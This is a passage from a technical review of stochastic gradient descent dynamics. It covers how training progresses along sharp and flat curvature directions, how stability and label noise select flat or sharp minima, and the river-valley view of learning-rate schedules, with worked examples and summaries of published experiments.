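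The two-parameter example explains the stall. With y fixed, x keeps fluctuating by an amount set by the noise, and the average loss does not change. But it does not fully explain why Bulk-SGD succeeds. If only y could move, x would stay where it was at the switch, and on average about a third of the loss would remain. In a network, the sharp directions turn during training, which may allow Bulk-SGD to reduce some of this displacement later.

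Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, worked out when such a split occurs on a quadratic loss with many directions. For steps confined to one group of directions, the average loss falls only if the learning rate is below

2 × [sum of λᵢ²wᵢ²] / [sum of (λᵢ³wᵢ² + λᵢκᵢ²)],

where the sums cover only that group and κᵢ² is the noise variance along direction i. In the two-parameter example, once x has settled, this limit is 0.0001 for the sharp direction and about 0.32 for the flat one. Any learning rate between the two makes a sharp step raise the average loss and a flat step lower it. Deng and colleagues show that such an interval exists for almost any mixture of sharp and flat gradient components when the two groups of curvatures are far enough apart.

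Song and colleagues found the same division for GD at the edge of stability, where self-stabilization, rather than noise, keeps the gradient aligned with the sharp directions. Updates confined to the sharp directions also failed to lower the loss with momentum and with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) extends the result to training in which several workers run SGD separately and periodically average their parameters. Keeping only the sharp part of the averaged update made training stall or diverge, while the remaining part produced most of the progress.

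### Scaling the two parts separately

Removing the sharp part of every step can harm training in ways that may not be visible in a short run. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, trained networks with Bulk-SGD from the beginning. It often matched SGD at small learning rates, but the loss frequently diverged at larger ones. For a fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.1, test accuracy fell as low as 19.9% when they excluded 20 sharp directions, compared with 40.8% for SGD.

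The cause was curvature. Under SGD the largest curvatures rose and then leveled off, but under Bulk-SGD they kept rising throughout training. Self-stabilization would predict this, because Bulk-SGD takes no steps along the sharpest eigenvector. Movement along sharp directions does little to reduce the loss directly, but it keeps the curvature low enough for training to continue.

In *BSFA*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) rescaled the two parts instead of removing one. They trained a two-layer transformer with 2 million parameters on SST-2 and, from step 4,000, multiplied either the part along the two sharpest eigenvectors or the remaining part by 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 or 3. Changing the sharp part hardly affected training speed, but larger multipliers produced more and bigger loss spikes. Tripling the flat part made training much faster. Tripling both, which is the same as tripling the learning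 rate, made training diverge.

Zhou and colleagues turned this division into a training method. When they halved the sharp part of each update and multiplied the flat part by four, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 needed 50 epochs to reach the accuracy that ordinary SGD with momentum reached in 200. For language models with 72 million and 134 million parameters, a version that estimates the sharp directions from recent updates was about twice as fast as the standard optimizer AdamW. The speedups show that the division is useful in practice, although the language-model runs scaled an adaptive optimizer's updates, not SGD steps.

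Together, the projection and scaling experiments show that the sharp directions limit the learning rate, while most of the progress occurs in the flat ones. These results are consistent with the theory in which many directions grow together, because each experiment compares a few sharp eigenvectors with all the remaining directions. Those can include hundreds with substantial curvature as well as millions with almost none.

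### How far the parameters spread

Gradients and losses show movement only indirectly. According to *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, Feng and Tu measured the parameters themselves and reported in 2021 that the parameters fluctuate more in sharper directions. Noise of equal strength in every direction would make them fluctuate more in flatter directions, and noise proportional to curvature would eventually make them fluctuate equally in all directions.

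In the experiment from *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* described earlier, the spread between runs leveled off along sharp directions but kept growing along nearly flat ones. Both behaviors appeared in an MNIST network with 386 parameters and in a small language model trained on Shakespeare to replace each character with the next one in the alphabet. These models were small enough for the whole Hessian to be calculated.

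The two findings are compatible if flat directions simply take longer to fill out. Leaving aside the small extra noise that the theory allows in zero-curvature directions, the variance along an eigenvector after n steps at a small learning rate is approximately

½ηc(1 − e^(−2ηλn)),

where c is the ratio of noise variance to curvature. Every direction has the same final variance, ½ηc, but the time needed to approach it is proportional to 1/λ. For η = 0.01, the fraction of the final variance is:

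| Steps | Curvature 10 | Curvature 0.1 | Curvature 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 86% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 18% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 86% |

Fluctuations measured after 1,000 steps would be larger in sharper directions, as Feng and Tu found. They would already have leveled off in the sharpest direction but would still be growing in the flattest.

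Time may not be the whole explanation. If noise grows as λ^γ, as Zhang and colleagues measured within single layers, the final variance is proportional to λ^(γ−1). At γ = 1.5, a direction with 100 times the curvature would have 10 times the variance, however long the run lasted. Longer measurements could separate the two explanations, because a difference in variance due only to time would shrink.

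The evidence from larger models is limited. The researchers started 50 runs from a trained transformer with 6.6 million parameters and tracked them along its 20 sharpest eigenvectors. At a learning rate of 0.001, the variance leveled off within tens of steps, and across three learning rates its final value rose roughly in proportion to η. The final variance was nearly the same in all 20 directions, as the formula predicts. However, the curvatures of these directions ranged only from 46.5 to 55.8, so this is a weak test of whether the final variance depends on curvature. The researchers did not measure flat directions in this model. They had also refined the starting point with full-batch steps, so the fluctuations may differ from those in the middle of ordinary training.

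### Movement along flat directions without escape

Progress along flat directions during training differs from escape along them. When Bulk-SGD lowers the loss, the parameters move down a gentle slope, often toward a minimum. In the two-parameter example, all the useful movement is along y, and it takes SGD closer to the minimum. An escape by instability moves the parameters away from a minimum and raises the loss.

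Diffusion along nearly flat directions barely changes the loss. It occurs at learning rates where every sharp direction is stable, and it does not involve the feedback between displacement and noise that drives an unstable escape.

The closest thing to an escape in these training runs is the catapult that Andreyev and Beneventano saw under SGD. Occasionally, several unusually sharp minibatches in a row made the steps overshoot. Batch sharpness and the loss spiked, then batch sharpness dropped quickly and began to rise again. λ₁ was below 2/η during these catapults, so the full-batch instability cannot explain them. Andreyev and Beneventano tracked the loss and the curvature but not the direction of movement. Projecting the displacement during a catapult onto eigenvectors saved just before it would show whether SGD also leaves along many directions in ordinary training.

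## Evidence on which minima are reached

Wang and Wu use one example to connect the direction of escape to which minimum SGD reaches. Their loss, L = w₂²/[2(w₁² + 1)], forms a curved valley where the minima get flatter as w₁ moves away from zero. They used a cyclical learning rate, which rises and falls repeatedly. SGD leaves the valley floor while the rate is high and returns to it while the rate is low.

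SGD moved considerably toward flatter minima. GD on the same schedule only swung back and forth across the valley, and extensive tuning of its learning rates did not change this. Wang and Wu attribute the difference to SGD's ability to escape along the flat direction as well as the sharp one.

### Why SGD moves along the curved valley

The valley floor has zero curvature, so the escape theorem predicts no movement along it. Minibatch noise cannot cause this movement either. The model's output is w₂x/√(w₁² + 1), where x is a Gaussian input and the target is 0, so the loss and gradient on one example are x² times the average loss and gradient. From any given point, an SGD step with a batch size of one therefore goes in the same direction as a GD step and differs only in length.

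Movement along the floor comes from the full gradient. If c is the curvature across the valley, 1/(1 + w₁²), a GD step does the following:

- w₂ → (1 − ηc)w₂
- w₁ → (1 + ηc²w₂²)w₁

The second factor is above 1 whenever w₂ is not zero, so both methods move toward flatter minima at every step they take while off the floor, unless w₁ is exactly zero.

GD can travel a fair distance this way. Starting from w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.1 at η = 5, where GD needs a curvature below 0.4, the formulas show the swings growing for five steps and then shrinking. GD settles near w₁ = 1.59, and the curvature falls from 0.5 to 0.28. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and Wu's report that tuning made no difference. The high-rate part of each cycle may have been too short, because the low-rate part leaves w₂ very small and GD's swings need many steps to grow back.

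GD and SGD differ in how stable they are across the valley. The figures below are again calculated, not measured. Averaging the square of 1 − ηcx² over Gaussian inputs gives 1 − 2ηc + 3η²c², which is below 1 only if ηc is below 2/3. For GD, the limit on ηc is 2. At η = 5, GD is stable wherever |w₁| is above 1.22, but SGD is mean-square stable only where |w₁| is above 2.55, so SGD must reach a larger |w₁| before its average squared displacement stops growing.

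When GD and SGD use the same learning rate schedule, there is also a range of learning rates at which GD settles and SGD does not. At ηc = 1, GD reaches the floor in one step, but about one SGD step in 22 uses an example with x² above 4. Such a step more than triples the distance from the floor and also pushes w₁ outward.

The 2/3 limit applies to the average squared displacement, which a few extreme runs can dominate. In the curved valley at ηc = 1, this average doubles at every step, but in a typical run the displacement shrinks by about a third per step. Typical runs become unstable only above ηc ≈ 2.42, higher than GD's limit. Between 2/3 and 2.42, SGD's progress along the valley must therefore come from occasional large excursions.

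The curved valley therefore supports the claim that random step lengths can carry SGD to flatter minima better than it supports the claim that escape direction does. Wang and Wu present their explanation as a hypothesis and leave open how the mechanism works in practice.

### Selection by stability

A minimum's stability can decide whether training ends there, whatever route the parameters take. If a minimum is unstable at the current learning rate and batch size, SGD will not normally settle there. Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, illustrate this with a one-parameter loss that has two equally sharp minima. It is the average of two functions:

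- f₁(x) = the smaller of x² and 0.1(x − 1)²
- f₂(x) = the smaller of x² and 1.9(x − 1)²

The average of the two functions has a curvature of 2 at both minima, x = 0 and x = 1, so GD with η = 0.7 is stable at either. At x = 0, each function also has a curvature of 2, and every SGD step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by −0.4. At x = 1, the functions have curvatures of 0.2 and 3.8, so a step multiplies the displacement by 0.86 or −1.66, depending on which function SGD draws. One step with each function increases the distance from x = 1 by 43%. SGD started next to x = 1 always left and converged to x = 0. This example has only one escape direction, and its two minima are equally flat.

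Wu, Ma and E call the spread in curvature between examples *non-uniformity*. To calculate it, they average the squares of the examples' Hessians, subtract the square of the average Hessian, and take the square root of the result's largest eigenvalue. For batches much smaller than the data set, their stability condition limits the sharpness to 2/η and the non-uniformity to about √B/η. In one dimension, the full condition gives the exact limit, including the 2/3 of the curved valley. In more dimensions, any minimum that meets the full condition is stable, but one that fails it may still be stable.

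They first measured the sharpness of GD's solutions. One network was fully connected, with 898,510 parameters, and the other was a small VGG with 71,410. Each trained with squared error on 1,000 images, from Fashion-MNIST and from two classes of CIFAR-10:

| Learning rate | Limit, 2/η | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
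| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | diverged |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | diverged |

In all but one case, GD reached a minimum whose sharpness was close to the stability limit. Much flatter minima existed, since GD reached them at higher learning rates. Stability therefore limited the sharpness, but something else brought it close to that limit. Later work on the edge of stability identified this as progressive sharpening.

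SGD's solutions also stayed within the predicted limits. On CIFAR-10 at η = 0.01, non-uniformity was about 100 for SGD with a batch size of 4, below its limit of 200, and about 350 for GD. Smaller batches also gave lower sharpness, which the condition does not predict. This is probably because sharpness and non-uniformity were roughly proportional in all the networks tested, so a limit on one also restricted the other. The theory does not explain this proportionality.

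The condition also predicted when SGD would leave a minimum. Wu, Ma and E used GD to find a minimum for Fashion-MNIST images, some of which had random labels. The minimum had a sharpness of 19.9 and a non-uniformity of 51.7. At η = 0.1, the limit on non-uniformity is 10 for a batch size of 1, 20 for 4 and 100 for 100. SGD left the minimum with batch sizes of 1 and 4 and stayed with a batch size of 100. GD left when they raised its learning rate to 0.3 or 0.5.

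Wu, Wang and Su replaced the limit on non-uniformity with a limit on the Hessian's Frobenius norm, √(B/μ₀)/η, where B is the batch size, η is the learning rate and μ₀ measures noise alignment. Stability under GD only limits the largest curvature, to 2/η, so with p parameters the Frobenius norm could be as high as 2√p/η. At η = 0.1 with a million parameters, GD's limit is 20,000, while SGD's is 20 for a batch size of 4 and μ₀ = 1. A minimum that exactly fits 1,000 single-number targets has at most 1,000 positive curvatures, which lowers GD's limit to about 630, still far above SGD's.

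In the experiments on small networks, the Frobenius norm barely changed as the networks grew, although the sum of the curvatures increased a lot. For VGG-16 and VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the norm was close to the limit. The experiment in which SGD left GD-stable minima within about ten steps supports the same account.

### What counts as a flatter minimum

Stability favors flat minima only if flatness is measured by the quantity that determines stability, which differs between GD and small-batch SGD. For example, a model with Gaussian inputs might have two interpolating minima, the first with 1,000 directions of curvature 0.1 and the second with a single direction of curvature 10. All other directions have zero curvature. At η = 0.05, GD is stable at both minima. SGD with a batch size of one is unstable at the first, where the curvatures sum to 100, but stable at the second, where they sum to 10.

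SGD could therefore leave the first minimum and settle at the second, whose sharpest direction is 100 times as sharp. The second also has the larger Frobenius norm, 10 against 3.2. Both norms are below the limit of 20 that the formula gives for μ₀ = 1, so the first minimum satisfies the limit even though it is unstable. The second minimum is flatter only when measured by the sum of the curvatures.

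Noise can favor a sharper minimum by every one of these measures if it does not follow curvature. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*, constructed a two-parameter loss whose average is

L = w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ + 6w₁²w₂² − w₁² − (1 + a)w₂².

Each training example adds or subtracts ½bw₁², with equal probability. With a = 0.5, the curvatures are 4 and 3 at the two minima on the w₁-axis, and 6 and 7 at the two on the w₂-axis. The noise is proportional to w₁, so it vanishes at the sharper pair but not at the flatter pair.

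Ziyin and colleagues proved that, for any learning rate below a certain constant, there is a value of b for which SGD can converge only to the sharper minima. These minima also have lower loss here, but GD started near one of the flatter minima would stay there. They describe their constructions as worst cases far from practice, but this one still shows that any claim that minibatch noise favors flatness needs an assumption about the shape of the noise.

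### Drift along a set of minima

SGD can also reach a flatter minimum without leaving the set of minima where it started. This happens under label noise, where random errors in the targets keep the gradients fluctuating even after the model fits the underlying pattern. In the simplest version, training adds a new random number to an example's target each time it uses that example.

Xu and colleagues summarize two early papers on this subject. In their summary, *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) shows a bias toward flatter minima, and *What Happens After SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) shows a bias toward minima with weaker noise.

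The mechanism needs only the noise formula from earlier sections. If the label noise has variance σ², the noise variance along an eigenvector of curvature λ is about σ²λ/B. At a small learning rate, the parameters then fluctuate across the valley with variance ησ²/(2B) in every direction of positive curvature. These fluctuations raise the average loss by

(ησ²/4B) × (sum of the curvatures).

The increase is smaller where the curvatures are lower, and the parameters drift toward lower curvature as if the increase were part of the loss. As in self-stabilization, the drift comes from squared displacement across the valley, but here noise maintains the displacement, so no unstable oscillation is needed.

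For the curved valley with a batch of one, this gives an average movement per step of

½η²σ²w₁/(1 + w₁²)².

At η = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, SGD takes about 6,000 steps to drift from w₁ = 1 to w₁ = 2, and the curvature falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Halving the learning rate makes the drift four times slower. During the drift, ηc is at most 0.05, far below the stability limit of either method. The loss never rises much above its usual fluctuations, and all the lasting movement is along a direction of zero curvature, so SGD can reach a flatter minimum without an escape.

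The drift stops if the fluctuations die out. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) studies a network trained to reproduce the noiseless outputs of a similar network, using each example only once. A rotational symmetry gives the trained network a continuous set of zero-loss solutions. At a small learning rate, SGD reached the solution closest to its starting point. A quantity that stays constant during training, not flatness, determines which solution SGD reaches.

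### Hopping between valleys before training settles

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that SGD selects among separate valleys early in training. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST by SGD with η = 0.05 and a batch size of 50. At various points, they copied the network and continued training the copy with full-batch GD. GD has no noise to carry the copy into another valley, so where each copy ends up should identify the valley SGD occupied when the copy was made.

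Later branches ended at flatter points with lower test loss. Yang and colleagues measured flatness as the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest curvatures. To decide when SGD had stopped changing valleys, they compared the test images that the branches misclassified. For each pair of branches, they divided the number of shared errors by the number of images that either branch got wrong. They defined the *freezing time* as the point after which all branches made nearly the same errors. The endpoints became flatter with later branching up to the freezing time and changed much less afterward. The average over 20 runs showed the same pattern.

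They then varied the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size from 10 to 500, with 20 runs for each combination. Stronger noise, meaning a higher η/B, delayed freezing even after they multiplied the number of steps by the learning rate to account for faster training. It also produced flatter, more widely scattered endpoints. Test accuracy varied only slightly, so the task provides little evidence about whether the flatter endpoints generalize better.

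In most settings, freezing happened no later than when the network first classified every training image correctly. The hops therefore occurred mostly before SGD had found a minimum. The branches also show only which valley SGD was in, not whether it crossed between valleys along sharp or flat directions.

Flatness is an uncertain measure in this experiment too. Training used cross-entropy loss, so curvature can fall just because predictions become more confident. Yang and colleagues note that flatness also increased during the GD branches. They attribute part of that increase to rescaling between layers, which leaves outputs unchanged, and argue that it affects all branches similarly.

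### The two-valley model

To explain the trend, Yang and colleagues built a landscape with two parameters, x and y. Training moves slowly along y, and a ridge at x = 0 separates two equally deep valleys, one sharper than the other. As y increases, both valleys become flatter and the ridge becomes higher. The noise is Gaussian with covariance 2σH, where σ sets its strength and H is the Hessian. For each combination of learning rate and noise strength, the researchers ran 2,000 simulations, half starting on each side of the ridge. Stronger noise and higher learning rates both increased the proportion of runs that ended in the flatter valley.

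At any fixed y, stronger noise weakens the preference for the flatter valley, so the result is less obvious than it seems. For each valley, E is the height of the ridge divided by the valley's effective temperature. If one valley is γ times flatter than the other, its temperature is γ times lower and its E is γ times higher. While SGD still moves freely between the valleys, the odds favoring the flatter one equal the exponential of the difference between the two values of E, multiplied by a factor that depends only on γ. With γ = 2 and E values of 3 and 6, this exponential is about 20. Doubling the noise halves both values and reduces the exponential to about 4.5.

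But stronger noise also keeps SGD hopping until y is larger, when the ridge is higher and SGD favors the flatter valley more strongly. In the approximate solution, this second effect is larger, and the odds of being in the flatter valley when SGD freezes are proportional to (ησ)^((γ − 1)/2). If the flatter valley is three times as flat, doubling the noise doubles the odds of ending there.

The preference for the flatter valley depends on both valleys being equally deep. In barrier-crossing theory, when noise is proportional to curvature, the effort E needed to reach the ridge depends on the squared distance to it. The bottom of the flatter valley is farther from the ridge in this model because a gently curved valley must be wider to be as deep. If both bottoms were equally far from the ridge, E would be the same on both sides and the exponential preference would disappear.

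The model provides no evidence about escape direction, because the only path between the valleys is along x. Yang and colleagues stress that the model favors the flatter valley even when both valleys are stable, which selection by stability would not do. Instability is harder to rule out in the MNIST network, because a valley where GD settles could still be unstable for SGD at the same learning rate. SGD would then leave it without having to cross a barrier. Testing SGD's stability at the end of each branch would help distinguish the two explanations.

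### When label noise leads to sharper minima

Xu and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion from an exactly solved model. They study networks that multiply several weight matrices together and learn a linear map with several outputs, where each output can have a different amount of label noise. They do not solve the training dynamics. Instead, they assume, following earlier work, that SGD effectively minimizes

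average loss + (η/4) × [average squared length of the minibatch gradient].

As the learning rate η approaches zero, SGD selects the minima where the gradients fluctuate least. Full-batch GD does not select among minima this way, because its gradient is zero at every minimum.

Near a minimum, the sum of the curvatures, which measures sharpness, adds up how sensitive each output is to the parameters. Gradient fluctuation adds up the same sensitivities but weights them by the label noise. If all outputs are equally noisy and their errors are independent, minimizing one also minimizes the other. Xu and colleagues prove that in their model this is the only case in which SGD selects the flattest minimum.

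Uneven label noise changes the result. An example is a network with two inputs, two outputs and two weight matrices that learns to copy its inputs, where the label noise has a standard deviation of 1 on the first output and 0.1 on the second. At the flattest minimum, both matrices are the identity, so each input reaches its output through two weights of 1. At the minimum with the least fluctuation, the two weights for the second output are about 0.38 and 2.67. Their product is still 1, but the sum of the curvatures is 18.7 instead of 8, and the largest curvature is 8.5 instead of 2.

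This imbalance reduces fluctuation because errors on the noisy first output enter the gradients of every second-layer weight leading to it, including the weight from the second hidden unit. Making that unit less active shrinks those gradients. The larger second-layer weight needed to compensate adds little fluctuation because the errors on the second output are small. As the second output's noise approaches zero, the selected minimum becomes arbitrarily sharp.

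The experiments agree with the direction of the prediction. In a three-layer linear network with noise of 10 and 0.1 on its two outputs, sharpness rose during SGD and stopped rising when Xu and colleagues switched to full-batch GD. With equal noise of 10 on both outputs, the network reached the minimal sharpness that the theory predicts. Uneven noise also led to sharper solutions than even noise in small ReLU networks, a recurrent network and a small transformer with two attention heads, with both squared error and cross-entropy losses. One of the ReLU networks was trained on MNIST, while the recurrent network and the transformer were trained to match the outputs of larger networks.

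The comparison in nonlinear networks does not isolate the effect of unevenness, because Xu and colleagues made the noise uneven by reducing it on some outputs, which also reduced the total. In the transformer, one output had noise of 4 and the other seven had 0.04, against 4 on all eight in the comparison run, so the total noise variance was about eight times lower. The total does not affect the final sharpness in the solved model, but in a nonlinear network trained for a limited time, weaker noise could mean that SGD drifts less far toward flatter solutions before training ends. A comparison at equal total variance would settle whether unevenness itself has an effect.

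The theory also assumes a vanishing learning rate, hidden layers wide enough to represent the map, and label noise that does not depend on the input. Xu and colleagues suggest that large learning rates might suppress the move toward sharper solutions. This is plausible because sharper minima become unstable at smaller learning rates. In the two-output example, GD cannot stay at the least-fluctuating minimum if η is above 0.24, while the flattest minimum remains stable up to 1. Noise may therefore move the parameters toward sharper minima until instability stops them.

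This is consistent with the earlier results on label noise, which Xu and colleagues say considered only networks with one output, where the noise cannot be uneven between outputs. As in those results, SGD moves along a connected set of minima without escaping it.

### Language models and the river valley

Xu and colleagues suggest their mechanism could help explain why sharpness rises in transformer language models. Common function words are often easy to predict from context, while nouns and verbs are much harder, so the effective label noise differs greatly between words. They did not test this on a language model.

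The river-valley account of learning-rate schedules in language-model training compares the loss landscape to a river running between steep banks. At a high learning rate, the parameters bounce between the banks but travel quickly downstream. Lowering the rate near the end of training reduces the bouncing, and the loss drops quickly even though the parameters make little further progress downstream.

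The two-parameter example of Song and colleagues, with average loss ½(1000x² + y²), behaves this way. If the learning rate is cut tenfold from 0.0001 once the fluctuations in x have reached a steady level, the calculated loss drops by about 31% within a few hundred steps, while y changes by less than 1%. Using the lower rate from the start would have avoided most of the fluctuation but slowed progress along y tenfold.

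In this picture, the river is a flatter direction and the banks are sharp ones. This fits the projection experiments, where most useful progress occurred outside the sharpest directions. But moving down the river is ordinary descent, not escape, so the success of a learning-rate schedule is little evidence of which way SGD would leave a minimum. Testing that would require starting a language model at a minimum, raising the learning rate until the parameters leave, and measuring their displacement along the Hessian's eigenvectors.
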